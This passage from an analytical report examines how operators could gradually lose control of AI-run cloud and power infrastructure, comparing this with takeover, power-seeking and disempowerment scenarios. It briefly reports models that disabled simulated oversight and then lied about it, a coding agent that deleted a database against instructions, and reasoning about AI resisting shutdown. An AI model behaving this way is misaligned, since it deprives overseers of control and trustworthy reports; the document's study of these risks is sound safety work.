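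Hendrycks and his co-authors add that competition leaves firms little choice. This seems too strong as a general claim. Without its lifetime model, Google would have had fewer empty hosts, but it would not have gone out of business. The pressure is probably greater in electronic trading, where being slow can mean losing the trade. But the premise holds even if no one is forced to delegate, as long as most delegations save something and none of them is an obvious place to stop.

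### Decisions multiply faster than reviewers

Suppose a cloud company's automated systems make 10,000 decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 is wrong. Staff check 1,000 decisions a day, which they choose at random, and they spot every error they see. The company then grows until its systems make 80,000 decisions a day, but it hires no more checkers. If N is the number of decisions, k the number that staff check and p the share that are wrong, then on an average day

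errors found = k × p

errors missed = (N − k) × p

| Per day | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Decisions checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors made | 1 | 8 |
| Errors found | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Errors missed | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 1.25% |

Staff find one error every ten days before and after, because N doesn't appear in the first formula, but the errors they miss rise from 0.9 to 7.9 a day. The catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that people notice and reverse, falls to an eighth of what it was, even though the checkers are perfect. A manager who counted only reported errors would think nothing had changed.

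Most of the extra missed errors come from growth, not from having too few checkers. With eight times as many checkers, the company would check 8,000 decisions a day and find 0.8 errors, but it would still miss 7.2. Each customer is also almost as safe as before, because the chance that a given decision is an unnoticed error rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 in 10,000. The higher count of missed errors is not by itself a loss of control.

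The more serious effect is that more harm builds up before people learn that something has changed. If the error rate doubled, staff would expect to find six errors in 30 days instead of three. That is weak evidence of a change, because if errors arrive independently, staff would find six or more in about one month in twelve even at the old rate. During the 30 days it takes to gather this evidence, staff would have missed 54 errors before the company grew, compared with 474 afterward.

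These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that staff choose which decisions to check at random. If they could pick out the riskier ones, they would find more errors with the same effort. The example also assumes that the error rate stays the same as the company grows, although a learned controller might improve with more data. It treats errors as rare and unrelated. A single fault that spoiled one decision in 100 would turn up about ten times in the first day's sample, and somebody would fix it. The example also ignores customers, who complain about some of the errors that staff miss. The assumption that checkers are perfect is optimistic, however, because people who supervise a reliable system may stop noticing its errors.

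People may not need to read all 80,000 decisions, because software could read them and pass on the suspicious ones. If people checked 1,000 decisions a day, keeping missed errors at 0.9 a day would require the software to choose decisions that are 71 times as likely as average to be wrong. This is demanding but not absurd, and banks already screen card payments in roughly this way. Without such a filter, the company would need to check 71,000 decisions a day or reduce the error rate to about one in 88,000.

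A filter solves the problem only for the kinds of error it can recognise. If staff see only what it flags, an unfamiliar kind of error may never reach them, and they won't know that the filter has missed it. They can reduce this risk by also checking some decisions at random, but the arithmetic above still applies to the errors that the filter misses. Staff also need to be able to judge the decisions they check. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, note that it isn't clear how human oversight would work when decisions are too fast or too hard for people to understand.

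People can also set limits in advance instead of reviewing decisions afterwards, as Google's engineers do when they adjust their scheduler's policy. So the premise is convincing for case-by-case review but much less so for control in general.

### Goals harden into measured targets

Wiener imagined a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. Every machine works, but the factory makes far more bottles than the owner can sell, and he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

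A cloud service could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an operator wants its service to respond quickly to everyone, and gives a learned controller the target of reducing the average response time. Out of every 100 requests, 99 take 100 milliseconds and one difficult request takes 1,100, so the average is 110. The controller then speeds up the easy requests to 80 milliseconds by making the difficult one wait, so that it takes 2,000. The average falls to about 99. The service has improved by the operator's measure, but one request in 100 now takes nearly twice as long.

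Winner thought the process could go further. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to fit the technical means they have, according to Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from his book. The owner of the bottle factory still wanted a profit. After reverse adaptation, he would judge himself by the number of bottles and see no reason to correct the machine.

However, people often notice when a measure has gone wrong. Engineers who run large services have long tracked their slowest requests separately because averages hide them. In the 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method of optimisation, which he later used to plan his diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After Dantzig ruled that out, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually relied on common sense instead. People can correct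 a measured target if they treat it as a first attempt.

Dantzig had two advantages that an operator may lack. The computer could only give advice, so he found the mistake before drinking any vinegar. A system with write authority may have acted thousands of times before anyone looks at the results. The mistake was also obvious. Whittlestone and Clarke describe a case that is harder to spot, in which police deploy AI to make a community safer and it raises people's reported sense of safety by discouraging complaints and hiding failures. The people who would normally raise the alarm then get false reassurance. Whittlestone and Clarke write that if nobody notices until society depends on such systems, correcting them may be very difficult or even impossible.

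In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection. He doubted that a world could stay for long in the condition the essay describes. He argued that if people have AI that is fairly well aligned with their wishes, they will use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as manipulative, click-maximising feeds. If they have already lost the power to undo such damage, he expected them to end up with a near-total loss of control.

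Christiano had already accepted part of this. Earlier in the exchange, he wrote that the period might look brief to an onlooker, and that an outright takeover might follow within about a year. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he thought a failure would probably not stay gradual, although many people cite the essay as a forecast of gradual decline.

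Shulman's objection is strong for AI that can improve other AI, but weaker for an ordinary scheduler with a poor target. A company could keep such a scheduler for many years because the harm is too small to justify the cost of replacing it. The premise is therefore most believable where the stakes are lowest. For the loss of control to be important, either the small harms must add up or the same poor target must spread through many essential systems.

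### Systems come to depend on one another

Technical systems need other technical systems to support them. Data centres need electricity, for example, and power companies need computers. Winner calls this a "chain of reciprocal dependency", according to an essay on his book in The Society Pages. The chain requires the means to an end and also "the entire set of means to the means". People usually commit to these chains gradually, without realising how hard it will be to get out.

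Learned controllers could add dependencies that nobody designed. A data-centre company might train a controller to run flexible jobs when power is cheap. The local utility might then train a forecasting model on the resulting demand and use it to schedule generators. This would change prices, and controllers at other companies would learn from the new prices. If the first company later ran its jobs at different hours, the utility's forecasts would be wrong until its model adjusted, prices would move, and the other controllers would respond. The first company could still change its own controller, but it could no longer predict the effects.

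Engineers can manage ordinary dependence well by separating systems with clear interfaces. If two programs exchange messages in an agreed format, the owner of one can replace it without rewriting the other. Well-designed dependence can also make a service safer, as when Borg spreads a job's copies across many machines.

An interface, though, specifies only the format of a message. A controller can still learn to depend on patterns in the messages it receives, and those patterns can change when somebody replaces the sender. Engineers might not find this dependence by reading the contract or the code, because it exists only in what the controller has learned. They could look for it by making small changes and watching what happens elsewhere, as companies already do when they release software to a few machines first. This works best inside one company, but in the imagined example the effects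 cross several companies, and none of them can see the whole chain.

It is not yet known how common such hidden dependence is in practice. Hendrycks and his co-authors write as though it will inevitably deepen. They reason that AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match. This explains why firms would use more AI, but not why their systems would become impossible to separate, since a fast system can have clean boundaries.

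### Withdrawal becomes too costly

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison does not help their argument much, because people can depend completely on a system and still control it. Governments and companies steer the grid by closing coal plants, building wind farms, changing prices and replacing substations one at a time. Control depends on whether people can change what a system does, and shutting it off is only one crude way to do that.

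The premise is more plausible if it is about replacing parts rather than switching off the whole. People can control a grid because somebody understands each part and can work on it while the rest keeps running. If every important part had a learned controller, and no one could still do the controller's job or build a different one, people would also lose the ability to make choices about individual parts. Hendrycks and his colleagues include this loss of skills in their account of entanglement, and it is probably the most important element.

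Sometimes an old method stops working because conditions have changed. After the Skolt reindeer went wild, herders could not simply return to dogs and skis, even if they still had them and remembered how to use them. Similarly, a cloud company might still have its manual procedures from when it had a hundredth of the traffic. Its staff could follow every step correctly and still be unable to keep up.

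On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said withdrawal might become impossible because people would have no other options or because the AI system could clearly stop them. Only the first reason fits a story in which nothing breaks, since the second requires AI systems to resist, which is a different account of losing control. Without resistance, withdrawal may bring enormous losses, but people could still do it if they were willing to accept them, so "irreversible" is too strong a word for what the slow argument shows.

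Historians complain more generally that arguments of this kind treat technology as though it advanced by itself. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. This is a fair warning about the fifth premise. Managers who believe they can never go back have no reason to pay for manual drills or a second supplier, and after enough years without either, they will be unable to go back.

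### A model of declining capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tried to put numbers on the loss of human capacity. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect hidden, long-term risks, and "gradual disempowerment" is a wider theory about people losing influence over society as AI takes over their roles. The model concerns public institutions in a future with very advanced AI, but it would apply equally well to engineers who hand over a network. Its main equation is

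C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ × D(t) − α × U(t))

C is people's capacity to challenge and change an AI system's recommendations. D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 in a year when they do. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8%, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. A second equation,

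D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t)),

makes delegation rise when attention-grabbing crises (S) increase and when capacity falls. Losing capacity therefore leads to more delegation, which leads to further losses.

An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity every year. If it starts with 100 units, it has 83 after one year, 69 after two and about six after fifteen. Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at the baseline rates, after 40 to 50 years at rates of 3% and 2%, and after 8 to 12 years when both rates are 15%. Familiar reforms, such as formal channels for contesting AI decisions, delay this point by several years but don't prevent it.

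The equation guarantees that these three scenarios agree, though Sahoo takes their agreement as a sign that the result is robust. The quantity in brackets can't exceed 1, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. If any delegation continues, capacity eventually approaches zero for any positive δ, and changing the rates only changes how long this takes. Sahoo also reports that institutions with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check and that the most ambitious reforms lead to recovery, but the printed equation can't produce a recovery. The paper doesn't specify the function f or the threshold's value, so readers can't reproduce the reported dates.

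The result depends heavily on the missing term. If training restored a tenth of the lost capacity each year while all the baseline losses continued, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level instead of disappearing. That might still be too little to run an essential service, but the model gives no basis for choosing between this outcome and the paper's.

The studies that Sahoo cites do not justify the 8% and 9% rates. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) for the claim that complex mental skills decline by 10% to 20% a month without practice. That paper is about short-term memory, not professional skill, and it argues against the view that the passage of time itself is the main cause of forgetting. For the claim that organisations lose capability when people change roles, Sahoo cites *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence,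 corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*, whose title suggests a different subject. The figure closest to the chosen 8% is for losses after the privatisation of British prisons. Sahoo attributes it to a 1989 book, but Britain's first privately run prison did not open until 1992.

The arithmetic is also wrong. Sahoo takes monthly losses of 5% to 20% from research on individual skills and scales them to between 8% and 12% a year. Over a year, those monthly losses would compound to between 46% and 93%. The 9% rate could still be about right for some institutions, but the paper gives no good reason to think so.

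As a historical check, Sahoo looks at United States federal spending on prevention, which by the paper's classification fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages make sense only as shares of the two categories Sahoo compares, prevention and crisis response. Sahoo acknowledges that a single country's budget is limited evidence and that the rates are very uncertain. A more basic problem is that budgets measure money rather than skill, and prevention spending could have fallen for many reasons unrelated to delegating decisions to AI.

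## How does this differ from other ways of losing control of AI?

The institutions Sahoo describes lose control without an opponent, because they delegate decisions and stop using their own judgement. Much of the writing on losing control of AI describes more hostile scenarios, or the decline of a whole society rather than one network. Four other scenarios are easy to confuse with slow drift in infrastructure. In a sudden takeover, a very capable AI system with harmful goals seizes control before anyone can respond. In slow power-seeking, such systems gain influence over a long period while appearing useful. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them. In accumulated shocks, repeated damage weakens society until one more crisis makes it collapse.

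| | Infrastructure drift | Sudden takeover | Slow power-seeking | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI need aims of its own? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How fast is it? | Slow | Abrupt | Slow, perhaps with a sudden end | Slow | Slow build-up, fast collapse |
| What do people lose? | The ability to change what a network does | Possibly everything, including their lives | Influence over the systems they use | Economic, cultural and political influence | The institutions and services they live by |
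| What would people see? | Good service | Perhaps nothing until late | Useful systems with growing access | Economic growth, with less of it going to workers | Attacks, distrust and unrest |
| Can people undo it? | Usually, at a rising cost | Probably not | Early on, perhaps | Less and less as they lose leverage | Not after the collapse |
| What remedy fits? | Alternatives, skills and tested manual fallback | Alignment, and central oversight of advanced AI | Limits on permissions, and checks for deception | Protection of human influence across institutions | Monitoring of many sectors, with shared data |

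### AI systems with aims of their own

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden kind of catastrophe "decisive". The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might kill people so that they can't turn it off, and then use their bodies as raw material. The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. It also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

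A system can end up with the wrong goal by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. A scheduler trained on last year's traffic could make a similar mistake. But a takeover requires a system that would act to stop people from retraining it, and the agent in the experiment did not do this.

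The usual reason to expect an AI to resist oversight is that an overseer could interfere with almost any goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so preventing that helps it succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses mathematical models that support this reasoning for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems. It also notes that some of the main models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. The models therefore give a reason to worry about badly trained systems, but they don't show how often training would produce one.

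Slow power-seeking is harder to distinguish from drift. In the second part of his 2019 essay, Christiano suggested that machine learning, like a competitive economy or an ecosystem, can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Until then, operators would give more access to systems that perform well, as they do in the infrastructure scenario.

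The difference would appear when operators tried to take some of that access back. With an ordinary scheduler, they might find that the work is expensive and that nobody remembers how to do it. A power-seeking system might also deceive them or sabotage their efforts. Researchers have produced simple versions of this behavior in laboratories. According to the 2026 report, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. This is evidence of how models can behave under pressure, but it has little bearing on whether a cloud company could still replace a scheduler that never resists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) keeps the two questions separate by assessing only power-seeking AI.

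### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

The best-known slow scenario without a hostile AI comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and because the systems need human work and thought.
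3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to survive.

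The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because firms need their labour. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. They also argue that even harmful ideologies have had limits, because an ideology that destroys its followers dies out with them, but that this limit would disappear if AI systems could spread the ideology instead.

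Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy is wealthy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop this even if they noticed it, because the firms that gain from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A country that held back would also risk falling behind countries that didn't. Institutions could check one another; a government could, for example, tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

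Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account and Kasirzadeh's from a sociologist's perspective. Both include feedback that makes the danger worse but, he argues, none that would slow it down, so they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, governments to diverge and some trends to reverse. He adds that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. He cites the historian Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

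This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance at some length. But they mostly give reasons why each might fail, without showing that all of them would. They have a better answer to Jedlička's appeal to history. Strikes and revolts worked because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers, and their argument is about a world where those needs are gone. That answer depends on AI replacing most human labour, so it is weaker for the early stages, when workers and voters would still have plenty of leverage.

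It also matters whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone doesn't show that it would be. People may still have real power to make decisions, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose each of these, and evidence that they delegate a great deal supports only the first step.

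### What the infrastructure case shares with it

Both arguments begin with the incentive to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues add an effect that could start before the AI is ready. A company that expects to automate a job in five years has little reason to train people for it now, and the resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. Engineers who know how to run a service by hand could easily become scarce in this way.

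The pathway in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) runs from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs. But people could gradually lose control of a cloud platform without mass unemployment, weaker elections or a change in culture. Google's Borg system was already assigning computing jobs to machines by 2015, so few people were left to displace in that part of the work.

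This makes the infrastructure case easier to believe and less frightening. Cloud companies would still depend on customers who pay and can complain, which limits how bad the service can get. Voters could still elect a government that orders changes, and taxpayers could fund a replacement. The harm would be greatest where these pressures are weak, for example if customers have no other supplier or can't see what has gone wrong. If gradual disempowerment happened as well, people would lose the money and political influence they would need to repair the network.

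The remedies differ for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and faster, more representative democracy, but neither would help an operator who can't run the scheduler by hand. A second supplier and regular manual drills would, though they wouldn't give workers in general more bargaining power.

### Accumulated shocks

Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive takeover with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices and use them for attacks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets,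 distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but most economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is complex and that monitoring could reveal when society is near a dangerous threshold, but leaves finding those thresholds to others.

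Kasirzadeh's 2040 story resembles the infrastructure scenario because it centres on a power grid, but the warning signs would be nearly opposite. People in the story have lived through years of cyberattacks, unemployment and surveillance, while outages in a drifting network might become rarer every year. A regulator who counted incidents would see the first problem coming but conclude that the drifting network was getting safer.

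Shocks could even reverse drift. If an outage forces staff to run a service manually, they find out what they have forgotten, and managers may then pay for training. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from both scenarios.

Kasirzadeh recommends governing decisive risk through central control of advanced AI, modelled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and accumulative risk through many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. The second approach suits infrastructure better because drift can cross company boundaries, but regulators would have to measure what operators can still do as well as what has gone wrong.

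### Active and passive loss of control

The 2026 report defines loss of control as when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Active loss of control happens because an AI system works to undermine oversight, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Passive loss of control happens because people stop overseeing AI effectively, without the AI working against them.

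The 2026 report concentrates on active loss of control and mentions passive loss in a footnote. The 2025 edition explains passive loss more fully. People may delegate decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them unless required to. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

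Active loss of control would require an AI system capable enough to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and defeat people's attempts to stop it. Passive loss could begin with much weaker AI, because the system only has to work well enough that people stop checking it.

Infrastructure drift belongs with passive loss but doesn't fit it exactly. The report's definition covers only general-purpose AI, and a lot of infrastructure runs on narrow programs like Google's lifetime model. "Outside anyone's control" is also too strong for most networks, because each company might control its own part well even though nobody could redirect the whole. And people can lose control while paying close attention. The managers of a scheduler may review its decisions every day and know exactly what they would like to change, but be unable to afford to retrain it.

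The definition of loss of control changed between the two editions, which helps with this last case. In 2025, it meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control". The managers would not have qualified, because they could pay for retraining. They might qualify under the 2026 wording if retraining were expensive enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". For infrastructure, that difference is probably more useful than the one between having control and losing it, because the cost of regaining control can rise for years without a moment at which control disappears.

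### Three grades of severity

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by its consequences. The mildest grade, deviation, causes limited harm and is easy to stop. Their example is a coding system that deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though doing so may require great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

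To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. Two of the 12 involved disruption of critical infrastructure. The line between deviation and bounded loss is damage of about $1.4 billion, which is a 2011 United States government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. They turn damage into a score with the formula

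score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means about 1.4 times as much damage.

Stix and colleagues intended to measure severity (how many people a scenario harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They had no separate data for persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both. They argue that this is reasonable for the scenarios they plotted, but it doesn't work for drift. A network that nobody can redirect is a very persistent problem, but it may cause almost no damage in an ordinary year. Their method can't give such a network a high score for persistence and a low one for severity.

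Suppose a drifting cloud platform wastes $200 million a year because its owner can't change the scheduler's goal. The first year's waste is far below the threshold for bounded loss of control, so by cost the case counts as deviation, although deviation is supposed to be easy to stop. After seven years the total reaches $1.4 billion and the case becomes bounded loss of control, although nothing about the platform has changed. Stix and colleagues recognise the general difficulty, calling loss of control a potential "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happened. They leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

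### How drift could help a hostile system

These scenarios can also happen one after another. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a serious loss of control if something triggers it, such as a system's bad goals or an ordinary malfunction. Infrastructure drift is one way to reach that state. The 2026 report lists three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the service is, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Operators who delegate more and more to a reliable controller increase all three.

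Dependence also makes people slower to act on a suspicion. Suppose operators think there is a probability p that a controller has become hostile and will cause harm H, and that shutting it down would prevent the harm but cost S. Shutting it down is worthwhile on average if

p × H > S, or p > S/H

If a hostile AI system would cause $10 billion of harm and a shutdown costs $1 million, operators should shut it down once they see a 0.01% chance that it is hostile. If they have lost their manual fallback and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, they should wait until that chance is 10%, which is a thousand times higher. They would probably also have fewer people with the skills to investigate. The system wouldn't have to do anything to gain this protection from shutdown, because its operators would have lost their fallback before it arrived.

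Some protections against hostile AI could make dependence worse. One proposal in the 2026 report is to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor less reliable ones. This could catch deception that people would miss, but operators might then need the monitoring system as much as they need the controller. A government might also approve a single well-tested model for every power company. A bad model would then be less likely to be approved, but it would do more damage if it were, because every company would be using it.

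Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, since malfunctions could still happen even if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals. This is plausible but is little help in judging how urgent the threat is. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century, while a yearly chance of one in 10,000 adds up to only 1%.

### How likely is each scenario?

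The 2026 report gives no probabilities for active or passive loss of control, and Stix and colleagues also chose not to estimate likelihoods. The report finds that expert opinion "varies greatly", from those who consider loss of control implausible to those who think human extinction is a realistic possibility. Experts disagree because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. According to the 2025 edition, passive scenarios have received particularly little study.

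In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to advanced AI and become extinct as a result, with four-fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate but give none of their own. Critch's estimate is one person's judgement, and it concerns the automation of enough industries to run an economy without people. It can't be used as an estimate for infrastructure drift, which is far less extreme and could happen without extinction.

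Even a large survey of experts would need to specify how to count cases that fit more than one category. Suppose a hostile system is able to take control in 2040 because power companies gave up their manual fallback in 2035. One expert might count this as a takeover, another as passive loss of control, and a third as both. They could then give very different probabilities while expecting exactly the same future.

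## How much of this infrastructure does AI already run?

How close these scenarios are depends partly on how many decisions operators have already given to AI. When a company "uses AI in operations", the AI may only give advice, it may write code that engineers then install, or it may be allowed to control live equipment directly. Large companies now use AI in all three ways, but they mostly hand over narrow decisions.

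### Advice

When a training job slows down on a large AI computer, the cause could be a faulty processor, a network link or the scheduler, and engineers often have to check a separate dashboard for each. In November, NVIDIA (2026) described how it uses AI agents to diagnose such problems on its own production clusters. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and a central agent calls on specialised agents for areas such as hardware, job recovery and Kubernetes. The engineer gets back a likely cause and a recommended fix.

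Here the agents decide where to look, while engineers still review the evidence and choose what to do. One lesson NVIDIA draws is that read-only investigation builds trust. But the company's diagram of the design also includes running commands to resolve a problem, so an operator could probably let the same agents act as well as advise by changing their permissions.

Many engineers would rather have AI give advice than make changes itself. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, asked 101 of them about infrastructure and operations. They wanted AI to take over tedious work such as sorting alerts, but they insisted that a person approve any change to a live system. They even ruled out automatic rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state after a bad change. One respondent doubted that an agent would know enough of a service's history to decide correctly.

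### Code that people install

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that writes and improves algorithms. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the most promising ones become the starting point for the next round. One result is a rule that helps Borg choose machines for jobs. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year and was recovering, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

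The rule deals with what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". Suppose two machines each have 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Four jobs that each need 2 cores and 16 GB fill the first machine's memory and leave 8 cores idle. Four jobs that each need 4 cores and 4 GB use every core of the second and leave 48 GB idle. Neither machine can take another job of either kind. If the scheduler had put two of each kind on each machine, both would have had 4 cores and 24 GB left, enough for one more job of either kind. Poor packing may not be the largest source of waste. Users ask for more resources than they need in over 90% of cases, according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025).

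People choose the problem, decide what the tests reward and install the code. Borg then applies the new rule like any other, and AlphaEvolve is no longer involved. AlphaEvolve has still influenced an enormous number of placements through the rule it wrote.

Readable code matters here because it lets people keep the result without depending on the AI. If Google's managers wanted to change what the scheduler favours, an engineer could edit or delete the rule. With a neural network, the engineer would probably have to retrain and retest it. Google DeepMind lists easier debugging and more predictable behaviour among the advantages of readable code. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli says engineers prefer code they can interpret, even if it performs slightly worse, because they have to debug it.

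However, an engineer can read a rule without understanding it. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examined rules that language models had evolved for fitting items into as few containers as possible, a simpler relative of Borg's problem. Under its strict definition, a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The rules failed this test. For example, the behaviour of one changed at a threshold of 21, a number that appeared nowhere in its code. The study did not cover Google's scheduling rule, which may well be simpler. Google could apply the same test by showing an engineer a new job and a list of machines and asking which machine the rule will pick.

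A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. The system had reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. In two days it had found better rules for managing caches, a job that used to take people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next AI chips. Engineers can safely accept a strange circuit if they can verify that it gives the same outputs as the old one. They have no equivalent check for a scheduling rule, because how well it works depends on jobs that haven't arrived yet. If AI produces such changes in days instead of months, engineers will also have many more to review.

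### Predictions inside a live scheduler

A Google model predicts how long virtual machines will run, and its predictions affect placement decisions in real time. The model has been in production since early 2024, according to *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025). Engineers set the policy and test new versions, but nobody approves individual predictions.

Most of the benefit comes from a small number of long-lived virtual machines, because the 88% that finish within an hour use only 2% of the resources. Worah and Maas estimate that each extra percentage point of empty hosts is typically worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. By that estimate, the smallest gain Google measured, 2.3 points, is worth 2.3% of a cluster's capacity. That is more than three times AlphaEvolve's 0.7%, although AlphaEvolve's figure is an average across all of Google's computing.

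Companies commonly run a model like this on separate servers. Borg, Google's scheduler, would have managed those servers too, so the scheduler and the model would have depended on each other, and a failure in one could have spread to the other. Google's engineers noticed this circular dependency and avoided it by building the model into the scheduler's own program. Automated systems therefore don't inevitably come to depend on each other, though in this case the dependency was inside one company, where somebody had the authority to remove it.

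Google had tested its more ambitious designs only in simulation when Worah and Maas wrote about them in October 2025. One puts short-lived virtual machines in the spare capacity on hosts that run long-lived ones, and it raised the share of empty hosts by about 0.4 percentage points. Another chooses which virtual machines to move first during maintenance, and it reduced the number of moves by about 4.5%.

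### Microsoft's network agents

Microsoft has given AI much broader write authority over Azure's network equipment. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system of four agents that can diagnose and fix faults in routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. Suppose a router begins to lose traffic:

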